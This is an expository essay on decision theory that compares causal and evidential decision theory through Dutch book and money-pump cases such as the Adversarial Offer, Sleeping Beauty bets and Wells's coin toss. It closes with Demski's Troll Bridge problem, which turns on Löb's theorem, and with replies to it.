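Backing the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 a game, and backing the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70. But just before Mary chooses, someone who perfectly predicts both her choices and the games announces whether she will win or lose her bet.

If he announces that she will win her bet, backing the Yankees will earn her $1 and backing the Red Sox will earn her $2. If he announces that she will lose, the Yankees bet will cost her $2 and the Red Sox bet $1. The Red Sox bet has the higher evidential expected value by a dollar in both cases, so she always backs the Red Sox. But the Yankees win nine games in ten, so she loses 70 cents a game on average.

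A follower of CDT cannot influence the game and, according to Arntzenius, keeps her credence of 0.9 in a Yankees win. She backs the Yankees whatever the predictor announces and gains 70 cents a game.

According to *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019), Ahmed and Price replied in 2012 that the argument mixes Mary's point of view before the announcement with her point of view after it. Totals over 100 games, calculated from Arntzenius's payoffs, show the difference.

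| | Games announced as wins | Games announced as losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always back the Yankees | 90 games, +$90 | 10 games, −$20 | +$70 |
| Always back the Red Sox | 10 games, +$20 | 90 games, −$90 | −$70 |

After either announcement, Red Sox backers do $1 better per game than Yankees backers. They do worse overall because they hear bad news far more often. But EDT never recommends a bet that Mary expects, at that time, to do worse. She expects Red Sox bets to do worse before the announcement, but EDT recommends them only afterward, when she expects them to do better.

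Ahmed defends the same conclusion in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* by counting an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent's evidence at the time of choice supports it. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging a theory by its conditional expectations, which is EDT's own standard. He asks why long-run results should be evidence that one-boxing works but not that backing the Yankees works.

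The profit that Arntzenius promises to CDT is not guaranteed either. He assumes in a footnote that the bettor has no credences about which bet she will choose, but Wells considers a bettor who knows that she follows CDT. Suppose the predictor announces a loss. The Yankees bet has the higher causal value only if her credence in a Yankees win is above 2/3. But if she is going to lose, the Yankees will win if and only if she backs the Red Sox, so her credence in a Yankees win must equal her credence that she will back the Red Sox. If she is sure that she will back the Yankees, she must expect them to lose, so under CDT she should switch. If she is sure that she will back the Red Sox, she must expect the Yankees to win, so she should switch back. She is in the same position as the traveller in Damascus, and she cannot expect to back the Yankees every time.

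Wells also lets the bettor pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. Mary pays, since she expects to lose 70 cents a game if she hears the announcements and to gain 70 cents if she doesn't. A follower of CDT who understands her own reasoning pays too, and ends up no better off than Mary.

It is also unclear how much we can conclude from such a strange case. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow uses "foreknowledge" to mean knowledge caused by the future events it is about. Mary has foreknowledge in this sense if the predictor's knowledge comes from the games themselves. Lewis thought decisions made with such knowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but Gallow argues that a suitable version of CDT can deal with them.

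### Paying not to look

Followers of EDT, like Mary, sometimes pay to avoid free information because they expect it to lead them to choose badly by their present standards.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows how this happens. If everyone must see the contents before choosing, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, because doing so yields $11 rather than $10 if the big box is full and $1 rather than $0 if it is empty. The predictor foresees this choice and leaves the big box empty. People who would take only the big box even after seeing the contents find it full and end up richer. Arntzenius calls them insane and thinks their wealth is no argument for their rationality.

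The theories come apart when looking is optional. Wells uses the original sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. Anyone may look inside the big box for free before choosing, and anyone who would rather not look must pay a fee. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes, and she expects

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $101,000.

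If she doesn't look, she will take one box and expect to win $900,000 (0.9 × $1,000,000). She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. A follower of CDT looks, since she will take both boxes either way.

Arntzenius traces the change of mind to the conditional credences in EDT's formula. Suppose Mary is undecided in the small game and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Her credence that the big box is full is 0.5, but her credence conditional on taking only that box is 0.9. Once she has looked, both credences will be 1 or both will be 0, so she must expect each to average 0.5. That matches her current unconditional credence but not her conditional one. CDT uses only the unconditional credence, so someone who follows it does not expect looking to change how she values the acts.

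Arntzenius counts this against EDT. He holds that nobody should be able to predict which way new evidence alone will shift her preferences. He admits that an agent with foresight may avoid a money pump that relies on such a shift, but he still finds the shift worrying.

Whether the fee for not looking is a sure loss depends on what the outcome is compared with. In the small game with a perfect predictor and a $2 fee, the follower of EDT pays, takes the big box and leaves with $8, while the follower of CDT looks and leaves with $1. The evidentialist has not lost money overall, and Wells accepts that causalists cannot use the case to show that she ends up poorer. But whoever collects the fee is certain to get $2, and the evidentialist would have left with $2 more if she had looked and then taken only the big box. Demski's buy-back argument compares an act with the same act without the side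 deals, and by that measure she has suffered a sure loss of $2.

However, the free alternative is hard to recommend, because it requires her to see both boxes and leave a dollar behind, which neither theory advises. In the Adversarial Offer with a Monday fee, by contrast, the free alternative is to turn down two bad deals.

Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but deny that Newcomb's problem supports it, since other theories that do not commend ostrich-like behavior also recommend one-boxing. They offer a new case instead.

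### Wells's coin toss

Wells looks for a case in which EDT leaves its followers poorer even though everyone has the same chances. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 (heads) or a bill for $4,000 (tails). The agent has to take the box, either for free or for $3,000, and with no further details, nobody would choose to pay.

A predictor then forecasts whether she will pay or take the box for free, and sets a light. He turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he predicted that she would take it for free. He leaves the light off if the box contains the bill and he predicted that she would pay. In the other two cases he tosses a second coin to decide. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

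Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent, Eva, follows EDT. The table gives her conditional expectations once she has looked.

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, the box must contain the cheque, because the predictor would have left the light off if the bill were inside. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is 2/3. If the light is off, the chance of a cheque is 1/3 if she pays, but the box certainly contains the bill if she takes it for free. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying whether the light is on or off.

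Eva knows this in advance. Before she sees the light, her choice gives her no evidence about the coin, so she wants to take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average. If she looks, she will pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free because its contents are already fixed, and gains $1,000 on average.

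The same coin fills the box for both of them, so Eva cannot say, as two-boxers do about Newcomb's problem, that the predictor gave her a worse box. CDT's advice is also stable here, unlike its advice to the baseball bettor, because taking the box for free is $3,000 better whatever the agent believes about herself.

Wells's calculations in the appendix assume a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. With his sums of money, the argument fails if accuracy drops below about 97 per cent, but lowering the price of the box restores it. At 75 per cent accuracy, his set-up implies that EDT recommends paying any price below about $1,333 for the box after looking at the light. Eva would then pay any sum smaller than that price to avoid looking. As with the Adversarial Offer, the argument works at any accuracy above one half if the stakes are adjusted.

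An evidentialist might answer that Eva only needs a way to bind herself. If she could write down both choices and have a proxy carry them out, EDT would tell her to look at the light and take the box for free. Wells grants this but points out that followers of CDT cannot bind themselves in his problem either, so the inability to do so does not explain why only followers of EDT lose money.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells has not described any decision problem in which the claim about EDT is true. He extracts four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up worse off. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two agents are not in equivalent situations at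 the first stage. Eva knows that she will later follow EDT and her counterpart knows that she will later follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen.

Weatherson doubts that this helps. One-boxers and two-boxers also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one. If such differences make it unfair to compare winnings, it is also unfair to argue for one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer. Ahmed's complaint would also excuse the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid the Adversarial Offer, who also pays because he knows which theory he will follow later.

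Weatherson gives an example of his own that avoids the complaint. A player sees a fair coin land and announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor who has foreseen her strategy, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player receives these amounts of utility:

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
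| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces "Up" on heads. If a player also announces "Up" on tails, the predictor has probably foreseen this, so he learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, and she gets 34 on average. If she announces "Down" on tails, he has probably foreseen that too and guesses tails, and she gets 44. EDT therefore recommends "Down" on tails. But a player who follows this strategy also reveals when the coin lands heads, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" on tails too. The predictor then always guesses at random, and the player averages 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall.

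Nobody loses money in this game, and Weatherson does not offer it as a refutation of EDT. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, EDT's followers would earn more than Gallow's, although that prize does not affect the choice on which the theories disagree. EDT would also favour "Up" on both results if the player could commit before seeing the coin. As in Wells's problem, EDT does worse because the player chooses after learning something.

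### Sleeping Beauty and her bookie

Memory loss can produce betting losses without any predictor. On Sunday, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to bed and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday and the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. *Halfers* hold that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2, since the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. *Thirders* hold that it should be 1/3, since if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

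Schwarz works through a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008). The bookie sells Beauty a $65 bet that pays $140 on tails, for an expected profit of $5. Whenever she wakes, he also offers her a $40 bet that pays $100 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT values this second bet at 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 40 = $10 and buys it. She leaves what she does on the other day out of the calculation because she cannot affect it.

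| | $65 bet on tails | Bets bought on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$65 | +$60 | −$5 |
| Tails | +$75 | 2 × −$40 | −$5 |

A halfer who follows EDT refuses the bets on waking. If she buys now, she will almost certainly buy on the other day too, so she would lose $80 if the coin landed tails. She values buying at 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 80 = −$10.

Christopher Hitchcock presented this kind of book in 2004 as an argument for the credence of 1/3, but in 2010 Rachael Briggs gave a book against thirders who follow EDT. The following figures, which are not hers, illustrate how such a book can work. On Sunday, the bookie offers a thirder who follows EDT a bet that wins $26 on heads and loses $24 on tails, which she values at $1. On each awakening, he offers her a bet that wins $10 on tails and loses $30 on heads. She has already raised her credence in tails to 2/3, and she also counts the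 tails winnings twice because she expects to accept on both days. She therefore values accepting at 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 30, or about $3.33. After taking all the bets, she loses $4 however the coin lands.

We can check each combination of credence and decision theory against both bets. The last row gives the value, as of Sunday, of accepting whenever one wakes.

| | Bet on heads (+$60 or −$40) | Bet on tails (+$10 or −$30) |
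|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | +$10.00 | −$10.00 |
| EDT halfer | −$10.00 | −$5.00 |
| CDT thirder | −$6.67 | −$3.33 |
| EDT thirder | −$33.33 | +$3.33 |
| Value on Sunday | −$10.00 | −$5.00 |

The calculation has to include the extra awakening on tails exactly once. A thirder who follows CDT includes it in her credence, and a halfer who follows EDT includes it in the consequences she expects. A halfer who follows CDT leaves it out, and a thirder who follows EDT counts it twice.

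In more complicated versions of the puzzle, a bookie can also exploit the two combinations that are safe here. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, gives a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT in a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem. He argues that this Dutch book and Hitchcock's together show that CDT is exploitable whichever credence Beauty has. He attributes the problem to CDT letting outcomes influence a decision even when the agent knows that they cannot occur. In 2015, Vincent Conitzer described a variant in which a bookie can exploit followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders.

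The Dutch books require the bookie to offer his bet on every awakening, and therefore twice on tails. If he offered it only once, the CDT halfer in Schwarz's example would lose $5 on heads but gain $35 on tails. If he visited only on Mondays and Beauty knew his plan, she would learn from his visit that it was Monday, and a thirder would then raise her credence in heads to 1/2.

A bookie who stayed awake would know on Tuesday that the coin had landed tails. Hitchcock therefore has him sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty, so that he never knows more than she does. He can still carry out his plan, because he only has to make the same offer each time he wakes.

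### A sure loss for two causal theorists

Schwarz does not think his book shows that Beauty is irrational, and he defends her by comparing her with a pair of players. Two boxes each contain $60 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Each player may open her own box and keep any money she finds. If her box is empty, she pays $40, and she pays another $40 if the other player opens an empty box.

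| | Other player opens | Other player does not open |
|---|---|---|
| Open | −$10 on average | +$10 on average |
| Do not open | −$20 on average | $0 |

Opening the box is $10 better whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. If the players are exact copies, each can be confident that the other will make the same choice. EDT then compares −$10 for opening with $0 for leaving the box shut, and recommends leaving it shut.

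Schwarz offers each player a bet before they choose. It costs $65 and pays $140 if the boxes are empty. (He writes that it pays if there is money in them, but his payoffs require the reverse.) Two copies who follow CDT buy the bet and open their boxes. On heads, each receives $60 and loses $65 on the bet. On tails, each pays $80 and gains $75 on the bet. Each loses $5 either way, while two copies who follow EDT gain $5 each on average.

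Schwarz replies that each causal theorist did the best she could with the partner she had. If she had left her box shut while her partner opened hers, she would have lost $15 on average. If her partner had followed EDT, she would have gained $15. On his view, followers of EDT do better only because they have better partners, which makes the game a version of Newcomb's problem. He says the same about Beauty, whose partner is herself on another day.

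A commenter on his post objected that Beauty's loss is worse, because one twin need not care about the other's money but Beauty pays for both of her purchases. Schwarz answers that the payoffs are the same. If refusing were the rational policy, Beauty would know that she refuses on the other day, so buying once would be worth $10 more than refusing. She can't make herself refuse on both days, because she controls only one day's choice.

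This defence is better than any available for the Adversarial Offer. The paired player can lose $40 because of her partner's choice, whatever she does, whereas the buyer of the boxes has no partner and can always keep his dollar by declining.

### Whether the losses are of the same kind

| Case | Who loses | Loss | Choices | What the act is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | CDT | $0.25 on average | one | a prediction |
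| The same with a Monday fee | CDT | $0.20 for certain | two | a prediction |
| Yankees and Red Sox | EDT | $0.70 a game on average | one per game | a game whose outcome a predictor has announced |
| Wells's coin toss | EDT | $2,000 fee for certain, $1,000 overall on average | two | a prediction |
| Paired players | CDT | $5 for certain | two | a copy's choice |
| Sleeping Beauty | CDT halfers, EDT thirders | $5 or $4 for certain | two or three | the same person's choice on another day |

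Over several choices, agents who follow CDT and EDT lose money in much the same way. The buyer on Monday and Eva each pay a fee because they expect to make a later choice that they now hope not to make. Each could instead follow a sequence of acts that costs nothing and leaves them better off by the whole fee. Eva could have looked at the light and taken the box for free, which would have saved her $2,000 however the coin landed. Oesterheld and Conitzer's sure loss therefore gives EDT no advantage over CDT unless Ahmed can explain Eva's fee in a way that does not also excuse the buyer's.

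The theories differ more in single choices. A follower of EDT with accurate credences never accepts a deal on which people with her evidence lose money on average, provided that she may decline it, because EDT evaluates the deal by that average. Mary loses only because she has to bet. If she could pass, she would do so once she was told that any bet she made would lose. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer follows CDT and accepts a deal that loses money on average, even though she may decline it.

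A causal theorist can point out that if Eva looked at the light, she would pay $3,000 for a box she could have for nothing, leaving her $3,000 poorer whatever the box contained. Yet among people who see the same light, those who pay finish $333 better off on average than those who don't. Schwarz would reject that comparison, because he thinks we should compare only people for whom everything outside their control is the same. By his standard, people who take Wells's box for free do better than those who pay.

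But the buyer in the Adversarial Offer still does badly by his standard. The typical buyer pays for the empty box when the other is full, whereas anyone who faces the same two boxes but declines to buy loses nothing.

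## What a betting loss shows about a decision theory

Philosophers have interpreted Dutch books in two ways, which lead to different judgments of CDT. On the first, the loss itself is the problem, because it is bad for the agent that a bookie can take their money. On the second, the loss matters only as evidence that the agent puts two different values on the same thing.

### The loss as a harm

Alan Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments* collects objections to the first interpretation. The mere possibility of meeting a bookie is a poor reason to change one's credences, just as the mere possibility of dying painfully in Venice is a poor reason to avoid the city. Most people never meet anyone who will take either side of any bet, and those who do can refuse to bet. Even if bookies were everywhere, the losses would show only that some credences lose money. David Christensen imagined a "Bayesian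 Thought Police" who torture anyone whose credences break the laws of probability. Fear of the police would be a reason to obey those laws without being a reason to think they are correct.

These objections are weaker when a Dutch book argument targets a decision theory. Credences alone don't determine whether to bet, so a person with inconsistent credences can stay away from bookies. In the Adversarial Offer, however, CDT requires its followers to buy a box, so they can't refuse without departing from the theory. A decision theory is also supposed to guide action, so betting losses are a more natural test of it than of a set of beliefs.

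Hájek has also pointed out that prices that allow a sure loss can allow a sure gain too. The agent in the horse race priced "Red or Blue" at 80 cents and the two single bets at 30 cents each. A bookie made 20 cents from her, but a generous trader could reverse every trade and guarantee her 20 cents. If she had reason to change her prices because they allow a sure loss, she would seem to have reason to keep them because they allow a sure gain.

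The same is true of Demski's bet B in the small Newcomb problem, which the agent values at $2.50 before her choice and at nothing during it. A generous trader could pay her $2.60 to issue B, then another cent to cancel it while she chooses. She would accept both offers and gain $2.61 for certain.

One reply is that anybody can receive a sure gain from a sufficiently generous trader. A person with consistent credences will pay 90 cents for a bet that is certain to pay $1, but she will not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. This restores the asymmetry, but how much harm an agent suffers still depends on whether she meets more bookies than generous traders.

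A sure loss is not always the worst loss. Hájek notes that losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid the Adversarial Offer makes a similar comparison, since he expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday otherwise. If harm is what matters, his problem is the purchase he foresees making on Tuesday, and paying the fee reduces his expected loss.

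### Why the loss has to be voluntary

Oesterheld and Conitzer count only voluntary losses against a theory, because any theory does badly in a problem that pays people for using a rival theory. Their standard excludes, for example, losses to a collector who fines every follower of EDT $10, whatever they do.

Suppose the collector fined only people who entered his empty shop, so that his victims could walk away. Followers of EDT would read the notice on the door and stay outside. A voluntary loss therefore requires a theory that recommends the losing option to people who know the rules, as well as a hostile collector.

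The Adversarial Offer meets this standard, although what counts as a loss is open to dispute in its usual version. The seller is right only three times in four, so the buyer's loss of $0.25 is an average, and a causal theorist can dispute the probabilities behind it. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that this objection no longer applies if the seller never makes a mistake. The buyer still thinks at least one box has an even chance of containing $3, so under CDT he buys one. It is always empty, so he loses $1 for certain in a single choice that he could have declined.

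The case has been called "devastating" for orthodox CDT. Schwarz defends the two copies who each lose $5, but that defence does not apply to a buyer without a partner.

### One thing valued in two ways

Ramsey's remark about a cunning bettor fits the second interpretation better. His main complaint was that an agent who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how someone described her options. In the horse race, for example, the agent puts a higher price on "Red or Blue" than on two single bets that together pay the same. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding valuations at the same time. Sure gains don't count against this interpretation, because the generous trader exposes the double valuation just as well as the bookie does.

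Demski's argument looks like a case of this kind, except that its two valuations come at different times, and Armendt's definition requires them to be simultaneous. The agent thinks B is worth $2.50, and a moment later she gives it up for $1 although she has learned nothing. Christensen compares a person whose valuations change over time to a married couple who disagree. A bookie could make a sure profit by betting with both spouses, but neither has to be irrational.

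A critic can try to find the conflict at a single moment, while the agent is choosing. She is still certain then that if she two-boxes, the big box is empty and B will pay $5. She then two-boxes and sells B for $1. The sale seems to fit Korzukhin's complaint that impossible outcomes influence choices under CDT. The impossible outcome here is two-boxing with a full big box, which would cost the holder of B $5. The agent is certain that this will not happen, but including it in the calculation lowers B's causal value from $5 to zero. If the predictor were right only 99 per cent of the time, the outcome would be improbable but possible, so Korzukhin's diagnosis would no longer fit exactly, although the two valuations of B would still differ.

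The causal theorist can return to her defence, which distinguishes how much B will pay from how much it would pay if she brought about a certain act. People often make such distinctions. Someone may be sure that if the barometer has fallen, a storm is coming, and still deny that pushing the needle down would bring a storm.

This answer meets the charge of inconsistency. One-boxers and two-boxers already disagreed about whether the second question should decide what she sells, so the critic cannot assume that it shouldn't. But with the bet, unlike in Newcomb's problem, she can foresee that she will judge her choice a mistake as soon as she has made it, by her own standard of holding the contents of the boxes fixed. After taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she can say that she would have been a dollar poorer if she had taken one. After selling B, she finds the big box empty and knows that,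 with everything else as it was, she would have been $4 richer if she had kept B.

Patrick Maher had argued that an agent would see a diachronic Dutch book coming. According to Hájek, he later held that accepting a sure loss need not be irrational, but that it is irrational to choose a dominated act, which is one that does worse than some alternative whatever happens. Suppose Demski's bookie returns after a refusal. If the agent buys B and sells it back, she loses $1. If she refuses it and later issues it for $1, she gains $1 by one-boxing and loses $4 by two-boxing. Neither course is better in every case, so by Maher's standard she may buy B despite the sure loss.

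Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it odd for causal theorists to accept Dutch book arguments for maximising expected utility but reject those against CDT. Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, and CDT is a form of expected utility maximisation. A causal theorist has a principled reason to treat the two differently if she accepts the older arguments because they expose an agent who values the same thing in two ways at a single time, but not if she accepts them because losing money is bad.

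### Bets that lose whatever the words mean

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a test of Dutch books that doesn't depend on the agent's regrets. She starts from a standard definition of logical inconsistency, on which a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. "All pencils are fish" is absurd but consistent, because it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. Similarly, she counts an agent as incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose money under every interpretation of the claims in them.

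Mahtani's example is Charlotte, who has a credence of exactly 0.75 that London is a capital city but is only 80 per cent sure that this is her credence. A bookie pays her 80p for a promise of £1 if her credence is 0.75. She is sure to lose 20p, but it seems too harsh to call her incoherent for not knowing her own mind perfectly. Mahtani's test doesn't count her as incoherent, because if "credence" meant, say, half of what it actually means, the claim that her credence is 0.75 would be false and she would keep the 80p. Mahtani uses the same method to reject the Dutch book for van Fraassen's Principle of Reflection, whose bets also rely on what "credence" means.

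Mahtani designed the test for credences, so applying it to CDT takes a further step. The agent in Newcomb's problem buys B for $2 and sells the same contract for $1. The payments on B cancel, so she loses $1 whatever "two-box" and "big box" mean. Her trades therefore pass the part of the test that Charlotte's bet fails.

But a sure loss on two trades that offset each other is not enough to show that an agent is irrational. In another of Mahtani's examples, a cricket fan thinks in the morning that the match has an even chance of being cancelled. By lunchtime, dark clouds have raised her credence to 3/4. A bookie who pays her 50p in the morning for a promise of £1 if the match is cancelled, and sells her the same promise for 75p at lunchtime, is certain to make 25p. The fan has done nothing wrong. Mahtani excludes this book because the bookie could not have known in the morning that her credence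 would rise.

Demski's bookie can know in advance that the agent will sell, because the sale follows from CDT itself. The remaining question is whether he is entitled to that knowledge. Mahtani imagines a bookie who sees a list of the agent's credences but does not know what the claims on it mean. This bookie could not foresee the sale, because the agent's credences do not change between the offers and he would not know that one of the claims describes an act she is about to choose. Mahtani says that what we let the bookie know should reflect what we consider relevant to coherence. Demski's bookie fails if we consider only credences. He succeeds if we also include how the agent chooses, but then we have decided that how an agent chooses must fit how it predicts.

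The single Adversarial Offer fails the test, since the buyer profits under any interpretation on which "the box he bought contains money" is true. CDT may still be at fault. If the buyer is making a mistake, it is paying for a box that he should expect to regret buying, and he can do that with consistent credences.

### Agreement does not single out EDT

An agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations agree is safe from Demski's bookie, but not from every bookie. Hájek notes that each converse theorem has the unstated condition that the agent also satisfies all the other norms. An agent who updates her credences perfectly but misprices "Red or Blue" is still open to a Dutch book. Likewise, thirders who follow EDT lose money in Sleeping Beauty even though their two expectations agree. Demski himself wondered in *Dutch-Booking CDT* how special a status Dutch book arguments should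 have.

Theories other than EDT also avoid CDT's losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer list several that recommend one-boxing, due to David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn, Roland Poellinger, and Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, and as they understand them, all of these theories recommend refusing the Adversarial Offer. Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory, on which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output wherever anyone runs or models it. If the seller predicts the buyer by modelling his procedure, then if he chose B1, she would probably have predicted this and left B1 empty. He therefore expects to lose by buying it, as he would under EDT, but he reaches this result by asking what would happen if his procedure chose B1. The buyer's refusal shows only that he should take some account of the link between his choice and her prediction.

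### The troll under the bridge

Demski wants something other than EDT because of a problem he describes in *Troll Bridge*. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, the colleague who had favoured permissive CDT and used the problem to argue for it.

An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and the agent will get −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which hardly anyone suspects of inconsistency.

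The agent is a program that searches for proofs of statements such as "if I cross, my payoff is 10", then takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. Demski regards this as a form of EDT, because the agent evaluates an act by adding it to its premises and deriving what follows.

The argument needs a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. The agent can apply this theorem with P as the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

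1. Suppose that P is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. By its design, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays more than −10.
3. The logic therefore proves that crossing pays −10 and also that it pays something else. It can also confirm that the agent crosses, by checking the proof that made it cross. So the logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
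5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent always finds this proof, concludes that crossing would destroy the bridge, and wades through the stream. But if arithmetic is consistent, the troll would have let it cross.

A commenter thought this reasoning was sane. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that crosses the bridge only if it can prove that crossing is safe would have to be inconsistent to cross. Demski accepts that such an agent has reason not to cross. He objects to its certainty about what would happen if it did, and thinks an agent that weighs risks is a clearer example of the fault.

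This second agent assigns probabilities, is certain of whatever it can prove, and normally takes the act with the higher expected utility. It also follows a version of the chicken rule: if it ever assigns crossing a probability of 0, it crosses. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing has utility −10. It then expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Again, a proof that crossing has utility −10 would make it true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it.

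This agent would presumably accept a small risk for a payoff of 10, but it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. It would therefore refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit. Experience doesn't correct this either. An agent whose credences come from logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then discover the proof and never cross again.

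Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players risk their queen and that a bad player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail. If the sacrifice looks bad only because of what it would reveal about the player, the reasoning is circular. When the same commenter pressed him, Demski conceded that the agent that relies only on proofs may be reasoning sensibly, but he did not concede this for the agent that weighs risks.

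### Counterfactuals that match but are not derived

An agent that follows permissive CDT crosses the bridge easily, because it can believe that crossing would bring 10 regardless of what it has proved about the statement "if I cross, my payoff is −10". But Demski thinks his Dutch book argument refutes a theory this permissive. He therefore looks for a theory between the two, on which counterfactual expectations equal conditional ones in real situations without the agent calculating one from the other.

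*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives an example of an agent that chooses by its counterfactual expectations, which are 10 for crossing and 0 for not crossing. To repeat the troll argument, suppose the agent has proved that crossing pays −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation stays at 10, so it crosses anyway. Crossing is then no longer a sign of inconsistent logic or of the chicken rule, and the argument fails before Löb's theorem can apply. Without the proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations differ only under the supposition that the agent has the proof, and because that supposition turns out to be false, no bookie can bet on the difference.

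The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent's two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who chooses differently from EDT. Since agents who follow EDT never cross, nobody could cross safely, and there would be no mistake to explain. His reply makes the same distinction as the standard of voluntary loss, between a problem that exposes bad reasoning and one in which agents are punished for their theory.

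Demski calls the theory he wants "restrictive", in contrast to permissive CDT. It would constrain counterfactuals enough that, with good feedback, what the agent learns about them approaches what it learns about the conditional expectations, but it must not let a proof about crossing determine the counterfactual. He has not constructed such a theory. One possible basis is the sealed conditional contract he considered for his market of traders.

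### A troll for the new system

Bunthut replies that an agent needs some method of counterfactual reasoning, and that a troll can target whatever method it uses. Building in an unshakable belief that crossing would bring 10 does not solve the problem, because another agent could hold an equally unshakable belief that crossing would bring −10. That agent would never cross, and Bunthut argues that it would be right, because the bridge would blow up if it did.

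Suppose the agent's counterfactuals come from a separate system of reasoning, X. The original troll, which blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, is harmless, since a proof in X that crossing yields −10 would not show that arithmetic is inconsistent. But a new troll can blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. The agent can now repeat the old argument inside X. If X proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses anyway, then X must also have proved that crossing yields more. X is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. If X is enough like arithmetic for Löb's theorem to hold, it follows that X proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross.

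X could escape only if it lacked some form of inference that arithmetic has. Bunthut points out that if we knew which form, we could give the agent a single logic without it instead of two systems. A method that doesn't use proofs might still come to imitate logic closely enough for a troll to exploit it.

Demski answers that he intends X to be extremely weak. Counterfactuals may break the laws of logic, so a proof that an agent will not both cross and get 10 need not settle what would happen if it crossed. He suspects that the troll argument goes wrong exactly where it assumes that such a proof does settle this. But he agrees that Bunthut has raised a serious concern. Even a learner that starts without logic could fall for the argument if it came to trust something like arithmetic strongly enough, and so could his own proposed agent if it gave the wrong traders too much initial wealth. He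 says his theory is meant to make crossing permissible for a rational agent, but he has no principle that would make refusing to cross irrational.

That leaves part of the problem unsolved, because if refusing is merely permitted, we cannot use the theory to identify what an agent that refuses has done wrong. Bunthut further concludes that if we cannot identify the bad inference ourselves, a learning method that picks up every inference we consider good should learn to refuse as well.

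Demski had introduced these ideas by saying he considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. In the discussion, he said he should have put this more modestly. A later commenter described an approach in which an agent would cross the bridge and its counterfactuals would stay in line with its conditional expectations, but had not fully formalised it.

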